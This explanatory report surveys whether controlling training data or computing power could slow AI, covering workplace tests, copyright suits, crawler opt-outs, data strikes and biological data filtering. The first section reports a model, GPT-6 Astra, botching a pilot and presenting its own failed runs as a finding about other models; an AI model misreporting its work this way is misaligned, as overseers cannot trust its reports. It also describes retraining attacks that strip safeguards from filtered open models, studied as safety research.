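Epoch AI has tested how well models do the kind of work that developers are now buying data for. It gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work, in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and research design. Each model had its own Google account and about the same background information as a new employee, and it attempted each task once, without human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

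*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the first round, the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65 percent of the standards Epoch AI sets for its staff. They did better on clearly defined work such as data analysis than on work that called for judgement. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited answer length so tightly that 22 percent of runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

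A second round in November covered newer models. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch AI's index of benchmark results.

These results fit Reed's argument, since little of the judgement involved in Epoch AI's work is recorded online. But they can't show that missing data is the cause. Work that is hard to grade is hard to use for reinforcement learning, so a developer with thousands of recordings might still lack a reliable way to reward good attempts. The models may also be poor at checking their own work, or may need feedback and a second attempt, which a new employee would normally get. To identify the cause, a researcher would have to train a model on records of similar work and see how much it improved.

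Models are improving quickly at some work that only people can grade. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a test in which human evaluators compare AI work on real freelance projects with a paid professional's. In eight months, the share of projects on which the best AI did at least as well as the professional rose from 2.5 to 16.1 percent, according to The Decoder. Better training data may explain much of the increase, but developers haven't published enough to tell.

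Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) describes an experiment that did give models plenty of relevant practice. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played an obscure card game up to 30 times and were encouraged to take notes and learn from their mistakes. Their scores barely changed and stayed far below an expert's 20 out of 21. Written strategy advice from an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 points, though a later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more.

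The models' parameters stayed fixed throughout, so they had access to the games only as text. Epoch AI thinks that training on such games would probably help. If so, today's models would not learn office jobs just by being used in thousands of offices, and their developers would still need permission to train on the records of that work. An AI that could learn from its own notes as a person does would not need this extra stage of training, so it matters a great deal whether automated researchers could find a better learning method.

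## Data and computing power compared as targets for regulation

Developers need both data and chips to train a model, so a government that wanted to slow them down could try to restrict either. Sastry and colleagues suggest four tests of how easily a government could control an input. Can outsiders detect it? Can its owners stop other people from using it? Can an inspector measure how much of it a developer has? Do only a few suppliers produce it? In their ratings, which date from February 2024, computing power does better than training data on all four:

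| Test | Computing power | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low |

### Chips and data on the four tests

A large training run is hard to hide. If Nvidia's H100 chips each sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ operations would keep about 32,000 of them busy for 90 days. At the power use that Sastry and colleagues give, they would draw about 41 megawatts before cooling, as much as tens of thousands of American homes use. By contrast, the 33 trillion tokens used to train DeepSeek-V4 take up about 130 terabytes at four bytes each and would fit on half a dozen large hard disks. Still, a satellite photograph can show a data centre but not what it is computing, and most data centres also do work unrelated to AI.

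Whoever holds a chip can disconnect other users, and a chip busy with one job can't do another. The holder of a dataset can also refuse to share it, but loses control once it is public, because every copy is as good as the original. Sastry and colleagues compare this loss of control with the US government's failed attempts in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

Inspectors can count chips and look up how fast each type runs. They can also count the tokens in a dataset, but that count is less informative, because a model learns much less from a trillion tokens of near-identical web pages than from a trillion tokens of varied text.

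The supply of advanced chips depends on very few companies. Only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced ones, and in 2020 TSMC held about 90 percent of the market for making advanced chips designed by other companies. Competitors can't replace these companies quickly, because the printing machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. By contrast, text comes from millions of people, and anyone with a copy can pass it on.

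These ratings treat all data alike. Custom-made data would score better, because its producers keep it private and four American companies hold most of the market. But a developer that all four refused to serve could hire experts to make the data, whereas it couldn't build its own version of ASML.

### The case for governing data

Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024), in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, argue that policymakers have neglected data as a way to control advanced AI. They expect good data to become scarce, which would create points at which a government could control how fast models grow. They also point out that data shapes which abilities a model gains, so a rule on data could keep a model from learning about one particular danger, while a limit on compute holds back useful and dangerous abilities alike. A data rule would also apply before training, whereas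 safety tests come afterwards.

A data shortage would take longer to restrain the largest developers than the argument from scarcity suggests. The Chinchilla paper has been cited as evidence that data requirements grow roughly in line with compute, but by that paper's rule, a developer with 100 times the compute needs only about ten times the data.

Hausenloy and colleagues concede five difficulties with regulating data. Data is non-rival, meaning one developer's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. It is often non-excludable, because owners struggle to restrict access to anything online. Copying it costs almost nothing. Attackers can tamper with it, for instance by planting harmful text on web pages that developers are likely to collect. Developers can also hide it, since moving a dataset takes only disk space and perhaps encryption.

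They match each difficulty with a proposal:

1. **Canary tokens (copying).** Publishers of dangerous material would insert a unique string of characters and register it with a regulator. Developers would have to search their training data for registered strings and remove any document that contained one.
2. **Filtering (tampering).** Developers would have to run automated filters that remove harmful material before training.
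3. **Reporting (non-excludability).** Data vendors and large developers would disclose their datasets to an auditor, including sizes and sources.
4. **Security (non-rivalry).** Developers would protect their datasets, and the programs that generate synthetic data, as carefully as they protect a model's parameters.
5. **Know-your-customer rules (hiding).** Data vendors would verify the identity of large customers, as banks do.

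None of these proposals limits how much data a developer can use. They could make training more transparent and keep some dangerous material out of models, but they wouldn't slow AI as a whole. Canary tokens also depend on honest developers. A developer who wanted the dangerous material could search for the registered strings to find it, then delete the strings.

Hausenloy and colleagues doubt that data will be a lasting means of control. Developers could generate synthetic data in secret, and more efficient models might need so little data that nobody would notice developers collecting it.

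### Regulating what a dataset contains

Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) go further in *Data-Centric AI Governance*, proposing to make the content of datasets central to AI regulation. They object to rules that single out models by size or training compute, because a small model with the right data can beat a large one. On a test of marking out objects in pictures, a model with 170 million parameters scored 81.7, while a Google model with 3 billion scored 73.4. This is a good reason not to ignore small models that specialise in something dangerous, but it is weak evidence about general AI because the test covers one narrow skill.

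Gupta and colleagues start their proposal with existing law. Governments already restrict personal information, classified documents and images of child abuse, and could apply the same rules to training sets. Developers would also document where their data came from. Before release, they would test each combination of model and data, and if a combination was too risky, they would shrink the model or remove part of the data. The proposal also covers data that a model accesses only when in use, such as company files that it searches.

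Gupta and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a model can produce dangerous information. In retrieval, it repeats something from a document in its training data, and removing the document usually prevents this. In derivation, it combines harmless pieces into something new, as a reader of introductory physics and chemistry textbooks might work out how to build a toy rocket. Rules on content do little about derivation, and Gupta and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody knew how much models could derive. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 show that they can derive a great deal, so a rule that removes particular documents probably offers less protection now than it did in 2024.

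### A cap on training tokens

A government that wanted to slow AI as a whole by regulating data would need to limit how much data developers could use to train a model. For example, it could ban training any model on more than 10 trillion tokens.

The cap would ban the wrong models. It would ban the 7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model, which was trained on about 22 trillion tokens using only about 9 × 10²³ operations. But it would allow a model with 10 trillion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, which would take about 650 times as much compute to train and would almost certainly be far more capable.

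Developers would have to count the tokens themselves, because only they see the whole dataset. But Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the number of tokens in a text depends on how a model divides it up. Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, according to Davidmanheim's LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026). The same collection of books could therefore exceed the legal cap at Anthropic but not at OpenAI. A developer could also fit more text under the cap by treating common phrases as single tokens. Counting bytes instead would solve this for text but overcount video.

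The government would then have to decide whether repeated tokens count toward the cap. If they don't, a developer could train a dense model on 10 trillion tokens four times and do nearly as well as with 40 trillion new ones. If repeated tokens do count, the cap limits the total amount of training for a model of a given size, which makes it partly a limit on compute.

Synthetic tokens are hard to handle under a cap on training data. If the cap excludes them, a developer could have one model paraphrase the text that another isn't allowed to use, and inspectors would have to tell human text from synthetic text, which even developers can't always do. If the cap includes them, it also covers a model's own attempts at problems during reinforcement learning, which can run to trillions of tokens.

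The rule would also need to define when the token count restarts. Otherwise a developer could train a model on 10 trillion tokens, rename it and train it on 10 trillion more. It could also train five models on different text and train a sixth on their outputs.

An inspector could read the training logs and examine samples of the files they list, but would struggle to prove that the logs were complete. Hausenloy and colleagues mention an emerging technique called proof of training data, which checks whether a model was trained on the dataset its developer declared. A cruder check uses the rule that training takes about six operations per parameter per token. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 10 trillion tokens should therefore take about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. If the chips assigned to the training run performed four times as many, the developer either processed more tokens than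 it declared or used the chips for something else. The inspector would need reliable records of compute to make this check.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, also argues that nearly all limits on what goes into AI research require a verified account of how developers use their compute. Without one, developers could break almost any such limit on computers that nobody monitors, even if the limit doesn't mention compute. Companies can already produce some of the figures needed for this account. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company divides its compute.

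Developers would have several lawful ways to adapt. The easiest would be to discard their worst text and keep the best 10 trillion tokens. They could also build larger models. On the refitted Chinchilla formula, a developer that had planned to train 1 trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens could reach the same loss under lower caps as follows:

| Cap on tokens | Parameters needed | Training compute, relative to the original plan |
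|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion | 1.6 trillion | 1.1 |
| 5 trillion | 6.7 trillion | 2.2 |
| 3 trillion | 81 trillion | 16 |

A cap on pre-training alone would also push developers towards reinforcement learning. Lorica reports that Anthropic raises this concern about any limit on pre-training, because reinforcement learning has its own problems with keeping models aligned. Anthropic adds that companies could use the extra time to find better ways to train models.

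### How limits on data depend on limits on compute

Most ways to save data, including larger models, ensembles, synthetic text and practice in simulated worlds, use more compute. A limit on data alone would therefore mainly increase the number of chips developers need, and developers with plenty of chips would cope best. A limit on compute would prevent developers from using more compute to make up for having less data.

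The cap of 5 trillion tokens would hold the developer back more if its compute were also limited. The original plan took about 9 × 10²⁵ operations. With no limit on compute, the developer could make up for the missing text by using 2.2 times as many operations. If a second rule held it to the original amount, it could train a model with only 3 trillion parameters, and its loss would rise from 1.8811 to 1.8864. A developer under neither limit could reach that loss with about 5.7 × 10²⁵ operations, so the data cap would raise loss as much as taking away over a third of the developer's compute. These figures assume that the developer uses each token once and can't improve the quality of its text, so the real effect would probably be smaller.

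Training on a quarter of the text four times takes no more compute than training on all of it once, and for dense models it works almost as well. A cap on distinct tokens would therefore have to cut datasets to far less than a quarter of their size before a compute limit made much difference.

Some improvements reduce the need for both data and computing power. Better selection of web text probably did so in Patel and Han's small-scale experiment. A learning method as efficient as a person's might reduce both needs even more, and a developer that had one could keep improving its models while staying under fixed limits on both.

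Limits on compute can at least slow the search for methods that need less data, because researchers need chips to run experiments. Limits on data do much less to slow that search and give developers another reason to pursue it. This difference matters more as AI takes over research. Patel and Han relay researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in training data came from trial and error, such as training models on different datasets and comparing the results. Automated researchers could do much of this work if they had the compute.

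### Weaknesses of compute limits

A fixed threshold for training compute becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two. To keep covering models of the same ability, a regulator would have to lower the threshold just as fast, and would gradually end up regulating universities and small companies.

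The 2023 US executive order on AI used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and most of the models that Anthropic released in 2026 fell below it. *backslashN's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026) called this very bad news for international agreements that depend on verifying compute, because computing clusters too small to monitor might soon be enough to train dangerous models. A reply pointed out that Anthropic was describing only most of its models, so its strongest ones may have used more compute. That makes the problem less urgent but doesn't remove it.

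Counting chips also doesn't show how they are used, and Hausenloy and colleagues note that nobody has a reliable way to monitor a data centre's use once it is running. Sastry and colleagues add that developers could spread a training run over many sites, and that some narrow but dangerous models need little compute. They also warn that strict controls could expose private or commercial information and concentrate power in whoever runs them.

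Pachocki proposes setting a minimum for a model's pre-training loss instead of limiting data or compute directly. Developers would agree not to go below it until they had better ways to understand and monitor AI. Better data, better algorithms and more compute all lower the loss, so a developer couldn't get around the limit by swapping one for another. But Kaplan notes that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, and a commenter on Davidmanheim's post suspects that developers could raise the loss on purpose without much harm to the abilities they care about.

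### What plans to slow AI rely on

Detailed plans for halting AI rely almost entirely on controlling compute. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) compares five such plans, all of which need substantial control over chips or their use. One would stop the production of new AI chips. Others would license large training runs, build limits into the hardware, or have countries deter each other with threats of sabotage. The paper lists 35 measures that such plans might need, of which 18 concern chips and computing and none restricts training data. The rest include whistleblower protection, limits on releasing models and bans on some kinds of research.

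The five plans are weaker evidence against data controls than they seem. Barnett and colleagues wrote two of them, and cite Sastry and colleagues as their reason for treating compute as the main point of control. The plans also aren't ready to use. Barnett and colleagues judge that governments could already carry out seven of the 18 measures on chips and computing, but that five lack even a working prototype.

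Proposals to slow AI without halting it also focus on compute. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in 2026 asking the US government to support tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. In one detailed proposal since then, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) would limit the share of its compute that a company uses to make AI more capable. They estimate that a cap of 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year.

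A rough calculation gives a similar answer. In their example, a company uses 64 percent of its compute for this work, so the cap would cut that compute by a factor of 4.3. If the company's total compute grew fivefold a year, it would return to the old amount after about 11 months.

The cap would cover data indirectly, because the full proposal counts generating and filtering data as work on capabilities. A company that used its chips to replace missing text would use up part of its allowance. Companies would log the datasets and chip-hours for each research job, and outside auditors would check the records. Larsen and Dean think that basic auditing would be too easy to cheat, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6 percent.

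In December 2026 a California state senator introduced a bill, SB 27, with a similar cap. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that the bill would apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations. It would also make them wait before using a new model to automate their own research. Because the cap is set as a share of compute, it would become outdated more slowly than a fixed number of operations, but it would let research grow along with the company. Neither of the bill's two mechanisms for slowing AI, the cap and the waiting period, limits the amount of training data.

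## Attempts to slow AI by withholding data

While governments debate limits on computing power, data owners have been trying to keep their data from AI developers. Most of them want payment or control over their work and are not particularly trying to slow AI. Some people who fear advanced AI hope these disputes will slow it anyway.

### Funding other people's lawsuits

In *Facilitate lawsuits to restrict corporate AI scaling* (2023), Remmelt Ellen asked donors worried about AI to pay for lawsuits by people AI companies had already harmed. Ellen, who co-founded the training programme AI Safety Camp, argued that researchers had made little progress on controlling advanced AI while companies had quickly built larger systems. Slowing the companies would give researchers time to catch up, or to find out that control is impossible. A court can order a company to stop a harmful activity without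 waiting for a new law or treaty.

Ellen later named data, work, uses and hardware as the four things developers need to scale AI. Artists, writers and privacy advocates object to how companies get data, workers to being replaced, safety engineers to careless uses, and environmentalists to pollution from hardware. Data came first in the funding request because more than 25 organisations were already defending people whose data AI companies had taken, and because Ellen thought breaches of copyright, privacy and contract were fairly easy to prove. The budget was small, with $45,000 to prepare a European copyright case, but Ellen thought millions could be spent on such lawsuits.

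In the online discussion that followed, a supporter of a global moratorium welcomed the lawsuits but doubted that any would finish within 6 to 12 months, because OpenAI could keep appealing until it was too late to matter. Ellen replied that a treaty would take even longer, since governments took from 1946 to 1968 to agree on one against the spread of nuclear weapons. Ellen also argued that many lawsuits can run at once and that each involves only a few parties.

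The same critic pointed out that royalties could satisfy artists without making AI any less dangerous. Ellen answered that artists want companies to ask for their consent as well as pay them. Another critic feared that "nuisance lawsuits" would alienate sympathetic people inside the laboratories. Ellen thought that years of good relations had mainly helped the laboratories grow.

A commenter who backed the plan compared it to opposing a coal plant. An environmental group wants to prevent the plant's emissions, while local residents want to keep their view and have noticed that the builders lack planning permission. Moving the plant elsewhere would satisfy the residents but not the group. The commenter argued that the group should still support the residents' lawsuit, because delays cost money, new sites are hard to find, and the owner may give up.

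This is a good argument for working with people who have different motives. How well it applies to AI depends on what a court orders. A builder without planning permission can't build, but an AI developer that loses a copyright case may only have to pay.

### What US courts have decided

The American cases depend on fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it was copied, and the effect on the market for the original.

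Ross Intelligence was the first developer to take the question of whether training AI on copyrighted material is fair use to a US appeals court, and it lost. Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020 for training a legal search engine on thousands of its headnotes, which summarise points of law. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the court rejected Ross's fair use defence in September 2026. Ross had already shut down its platform in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit. The ruling may not help authors much, because Ross's program found existing court opinions and didn't generate text. The judges stressed that theirs was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

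In 2025, Meta won a case brought by authors, but the judge, Vince Chhabria, said the plaintiffs had made the wrong arguments. According to Transformer's *The AI copyright question has no easy answers*, he thought authors would often win if they could prove "market dilution", in which competing AI-generated works reduce their sales. Proving this requires evidence about sales, which is hard to produce.

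The largest case combines about a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft, including those of the New York Times and the Authors Guild. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers claim rights in 10.8 million works. Both sides have asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide the fair use question without a trial, and in November 2026 he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI Draws More than 50 (Very Illuminating) Amicus* (Albanese, 2026) notes that the US Department of Justice urged the court in September to treat AI training as fair use. Ellen had argued that lobbyists could dilute new regulations but that a company facing a lawsuit could only try not to lose; in this case, the government is supporting the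 company's defense.

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 and was still waiting for a ruling almost three years later. OpenAI went from GPT-4 to GPT-6 in that time, so the critic who called courts too slow has been right so far.

Plaintiffs have kept filing lawsuits despite the delays. *Master list of lawsuits v. AI* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2024), which is still being updated, counted 65 copyright suits against AI companies by December 2025. Plaintiffs filed eight more in November 2026, according to *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026), a round-up from a group that represents copyright owners.

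### Bartz v. Anthropic

The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. It had also bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books and scanning purchased copies were fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not.

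Facing a trial over the piracy, Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion. ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books. Authors and publishers have claimed about 91 percent of the books. A judge gave final approval on July 20, 2026, after rejecting objections that the payout was too small. The first payments were expected in the week of November 23, according to a November notice on Anthropic Copyright Settlement, the official website for claimants. These would cover about 70 percent of each award, with the rest to follow after Anthropic's final payment into the fund.

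A lawyer for the authors called the settlement the largest known copyright recovery, but it took very little text away from Anthropic. The company had to destroy the pirated files but could keep the models it had trained. If the 482,000 books average 100,000 words each, they hold about 64 billion tokens, or 0.2 percent of the number in DeepSeek-V4's training set. Books are better training material than most web pages, so their share of the value is probably higher.

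Alsup's ruling also describes a legal way to get the same text. If used copies cost $10 each, a developer could buy all 482,000 books for about $5 million and then pay to scan them. Under his reasoning, an author whose book is on sale can't stop a company from buying a copy and training on it, but other judges may disagree with him about fair use.

### European law

Ellen expected lawsuits to do better in Europe, where the law gives copyright owners more control. A 2019 EU directive lets companies copy works they have lawful access to for automated analysis (text and data mining), unless the owners reserve their rights. For online material, they must do so in a machine-readable form.

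In November 2025, a regional court in Munich ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters. ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics of nine German songs in response to simple requests. The court held that the model's parameters therefore contained copies of the lyrics, and that the copyright exception for data mining didn't cover them. If higher courts agree, this reasoning could threaten developers more than the American settlement does, because a copyright owner could ask a court to ban the model itself. But it applies only to text a model has memorised, and developers could respond by buying licences or training in ways that reduce memorisation.

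The High Court in London reached the opposite conclusion in the same month, rejecting a claim by the picture agency Getty Images that the image generator Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy. The court reasoned that the model doesn't store the photographs. Getty had already dropped its claim about the training itself, for lack of evidence that any of it took place in Britain. If one country restricts training, a developer can train the model in another and still offer it in the first.

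Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers that release new general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for respecting copyright, including opt-outs. According to the Act's preamble, this applies wherever the model was trained. Developers must also publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's template for the summary has developers list the large public datasets they used and the main websites they scraped, defined as the top 10 percent by amount of content. From August 2026, the Commission can enforce these rules with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

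A newspaper may learn from a summary of this kind that a company has scraped its site, but not which articles the company used. The summary also doesn't remove any text from a training set, though the duty to respect opt-outs could if enough owners opt out.

### Opt-outs and blocked crawlers

Website owners usually opt out with a file called robots.txt, which lists the crawlers (programs that collect web pages) that may not visit. The file is only a request, which crawlers can ignore. Owners can also configure their servers to block known crawlers, though some crawlers disguise themselves.

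Opt-outs spread quickly after ChatGPT appeared. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit training data, studied the websites behind C4, a widely used collection of web text. By 2024, sites that supplied about 5 percent of C4's text had barred AI crawlers completely, most of them within a single year. Among the most important and actively maintained sites, the share was over 28 percent. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers.

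These restrictions don't affect existing copies of web text, such as C4, which dates from 2019. They matter more for recent news and research, and for chatbots that look up web pages while answering. Rijo reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told the court in the OpenAI case that training was probably fair use, but that fetching pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not.

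Blocking crawlers also affects people who have nothing to do with frontier AI. Noble, writing on the technology site Techdirt, notes that archives and price-comparison services depend on crawlers too. A developer can often pay to get past a block. The Laboratorium, a blog on law and technology, describes the result as a shortage of open training data, since more data is now available only to those who pay.

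### Data strikes

People can also withhold data without going to court. In a 2026 guide, the computer scientist Nick Vincent describes three tactics. In a data strike, people delete their data or stop producing it for a company. In "conscious data contribution", they give it to a competitor instead. In data poisoning, they alter it so that it harms the model. Only data strikes and poisoning could slow AI as a whole, and Vincent warns that poisoning is legally and ethically complicated.

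Larger datasets have made it harder for ordinary users to slow AI by withholding their data. In Vincent's hypothetical example, one person's data might raise a model's accuracy from 80 to 90 percent if ten people contribute, but by only 0.001 percentage points if ten million do. One person's share of today's training sets is similarly small. A writer who published 10 million words, far more than most authors ever do, would account for about 13 million tokens, or one part in 2.5 million of DeepSeek-V4's training data. Almost two million such writers would have to withdraw everything to remove three quarters of the dataset, and a developer of dense models could largely make up for that loss by repeating the remaining data.

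Vincent thinks small groups still have power where data is scarce. As companies adapt models to more specialised work, they reach fields with perhaps ten true experts. Those experts can refuse to write examples or, more effectively, refuse to judge whether a model's answers are right. A developer can buy more text elsewhere, but it can't easily find ten more experts. But developers pay well for this work, so each expert gains by breaking the strike. Even a successful strike would slow AI in one specialty and barely affect its general abilities.

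### Raising the price or closing the supply

A developer that faces a higher price for data can pay and carry on training, whereas one whose supply has closed can't get the data at any price. The two overlap if the price is high enough. US law sets damages for copyright infringement at $750 to $150,000 per work in most cases, with amounts above $30,000 reserved for wilful infringement. Different prices would have very different effects:

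| Price per work | 482,000 books in the Anthropic settlement | 10.8 million works in the OpenAI case |
|---|---|---|
| $10 (a used book) | $5 million | – |
| $750 (usual legal minimum) | $360 million | $8.1 billion |
| $3,100 (average in the settlement) | $1.5 billion | $33 billion |
| $150,000 (legal maximum) | $72 billion | $1.6 trillion |

The legal maximum would bankrupt any AI company. Even if OpenAI lost, it would probably owe far less than the amount in the last column, because a court may count a whole issue of a newspaper as one work. But a bill of $33 billion would force it to cut back, so this case could still slow AI, which the others haven't done. If a rule made developers pay for all their training data, 33 trillion tokens would cost about $770 billion at the settlement's average price per token.

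Developers have so far paid little compared with what they spend on computing. The $1.5 billion settlement equals about two weeks of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure, which is nearly $10 billion a quarter. It is also a few percent of the tens of billions of dollars needed to build and equip a one-gigawatt data centre. But it would have paid for about ten training runs of 10²⁶ operations, each of which takes about 70 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100 and costs around $140 million at $2 an hour. The settlement was also a heavier burden when Anthropic agreed to it in September 2025, the month it raised $13 billion from investors.

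Nobody has published evidence that a lawsuit, an opt-out or a strike delayed a frontier model or made it noticeably worse. Anthropic's Claude Fable produced its counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture the same month the court approved the settlement. Small effects could have gone unnoticed, because companies don't reveal which sources they avoided on legal advice or what their models would have scored with them. A delay of many months at a leading company would have been easier to notice.

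The critic who predicted that payment would settle the artists' claims has also been largely right. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) tracks which news publishers are suing AI companies and which are signing deals with them, and some do both. The New York Times was suing OpenAI when it agreed in 2025 to license its articles to Amazon, for $20 million to $25 million a year according to the Wall Street Journal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, suspects that much of the litigation is a "scramble for leverage in settlement negotiations". EFF supports OpenAI's side in the fair use case, but the deals fit its description. Ellen may still be right that many individual artists care more about having a say than about being paid, but publishers and other large rights holders have more money for lawyers and have been willing to sell.

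If developers must pay for data, the largest companies can do so most easily. EFF argues that broad licensing requirements would entrench them and shut out small developers. Legal costs alone forced Ross to close, while Anthropic paid $1.5 billion and continued to release leading models. Developers that publish their training data, as the K2-Horizon team did, are also easier to sue, because anyone can look up what they copied. Lawsuits over data are therefore more likely to stop universities and start-ups than the companies Ellen wanted to slow.

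## Limits on particular data: hazardous research, national datasets and model outputs

Lawsuits and opt-outs over ordinary text have done little to slow AI. A specialised dataset ought to be easier to control, because it may have a single owner who has never shared it. People are trying to control research that could help someone make a biological weapon, records that only one country has, and answers from leading AI models.

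### Filtering dangerous biology out of training

A developer can keep hazardous knowledge out of a model by deleting the texts that contain it before pre-training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. A program searched the training documents for technical terms that are common in papers on dangerous biology. The strictest filter deleted every document with two or more of these terms, which removed 8 to 9 percent of the collection. This was more than necessary, because a second program judged that almost half of the documents flagged for the last stage of training were harmless.

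The team then tested the models on background knowledge that is relevant to biological threats but not dangerous in itself. On the harder of two test formats, the filtered models did no better than chance. On tests of common sense, reading comprehension and other subjects, they did about as well as a model trained on the unfiltered data.

Anyone who downloads an open model can train it further, and a few hundred steps are usually enough to defeat safeguards added after pre-training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. This is still a modest barrier, because each such attack took only about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. O'Brien and colleagues expect attackers to have more trouble finding suitable text than computing power. Their own attacks used about 24,000 documents from a project that had cost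 more than $200,000, and those documents were fairly harmless.

A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. When the researchers gave filtered models a scientific abstract along with each question, the models answered well. A second safeguard, which scrambles the model's internal processing of the topic, prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. Filtering therefore offers less protection if a model can search the web and the dangerous material is easy to find there, although a person could then also read it without the model.

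Filtering may work better in larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They compared deleting whole documents with hiding only the medical words and phrases inside them. When they hid words and phrases, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. When they deleted whole documents, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one thirtieth of the compute. Both effects grew with model size.

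That trend may not continue in frontier models. DeepSeek-V4 has almost 900 times as many parameters as the largest of these models, and a more capable model may be able to derive some of the deleted facts from the remaining text. Nobody has published a test at that scale. Filtering also seems to work only for precise knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it can't remove general tendencies, such as writing abusive text, because these don't depend on specific facts.

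A developer can filter out almost a tenth of its training documents, train twice on a small part of the rest, and end up with a model that is about as capable at everything except the filtered subject. This makes filtering attractive, but it is also why filtering fails to slow general AI.

### Tiers of access to biological data

Each developer decides whether to filter its data, and anyone who has the deleted material can put it back. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes restricting the most dangerous data before developers get it. The paper mainly concerns specialised models that learn from DNA and proteins as language models learn from text. When the developers of two such models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left out data on certain viruses, the models became noticeably worse at tasks involving those viruses. Further training on that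 kind of data restored some of Evo 2's ability.

The proposal sorts data into five levels:

| Level | What it covers, broadly | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | Unrestricted |
| 1 | General data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed, with records of use |
| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with a verified identity |
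| 3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect people | Approval for each use |
| 4 | Variants more dangerous than known natural ones | Screening in advance |

At the two highest levels, scientists would send their programs to a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that holds the data. The data would stay inside, and staff would check the results before releasing them. If a scientist trained a model on the most hazardous data, the model's parameters would have to stay inside too. Medical researchers already use such systems for patient records, but Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that large AI training runs would need special computing clusters.

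An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would bind privately funded scientists as well as those with government grants. Scientists would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal them. The board would lift restrictions on any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, because sharing data openly during an outbreak saves lives.

*BioTIER* (2026) proposes something similar for language models. Developers would remove one category of hazardous content from pre-training and have the model refuse questions about it. Verified scientists could get help with a second, less restricted category. Organisations in neighbouring fields already verify researchers through their institutions, but nobody has deployed such checks systematically for AI and biological risks.

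For biological models that could be dangerous, data is probably a better target for controls than chips. A specialised biological model can be small enough to train without a large data centre, whereas producing new data on dangerous viruses takes a laboratory, money and rare expertise. In 1975, scientists at the Asilomar conference agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering. At a meeting for its 50th anniversary, more than 100 researchers endorsed controls on data to prevent harmful uses of AI.

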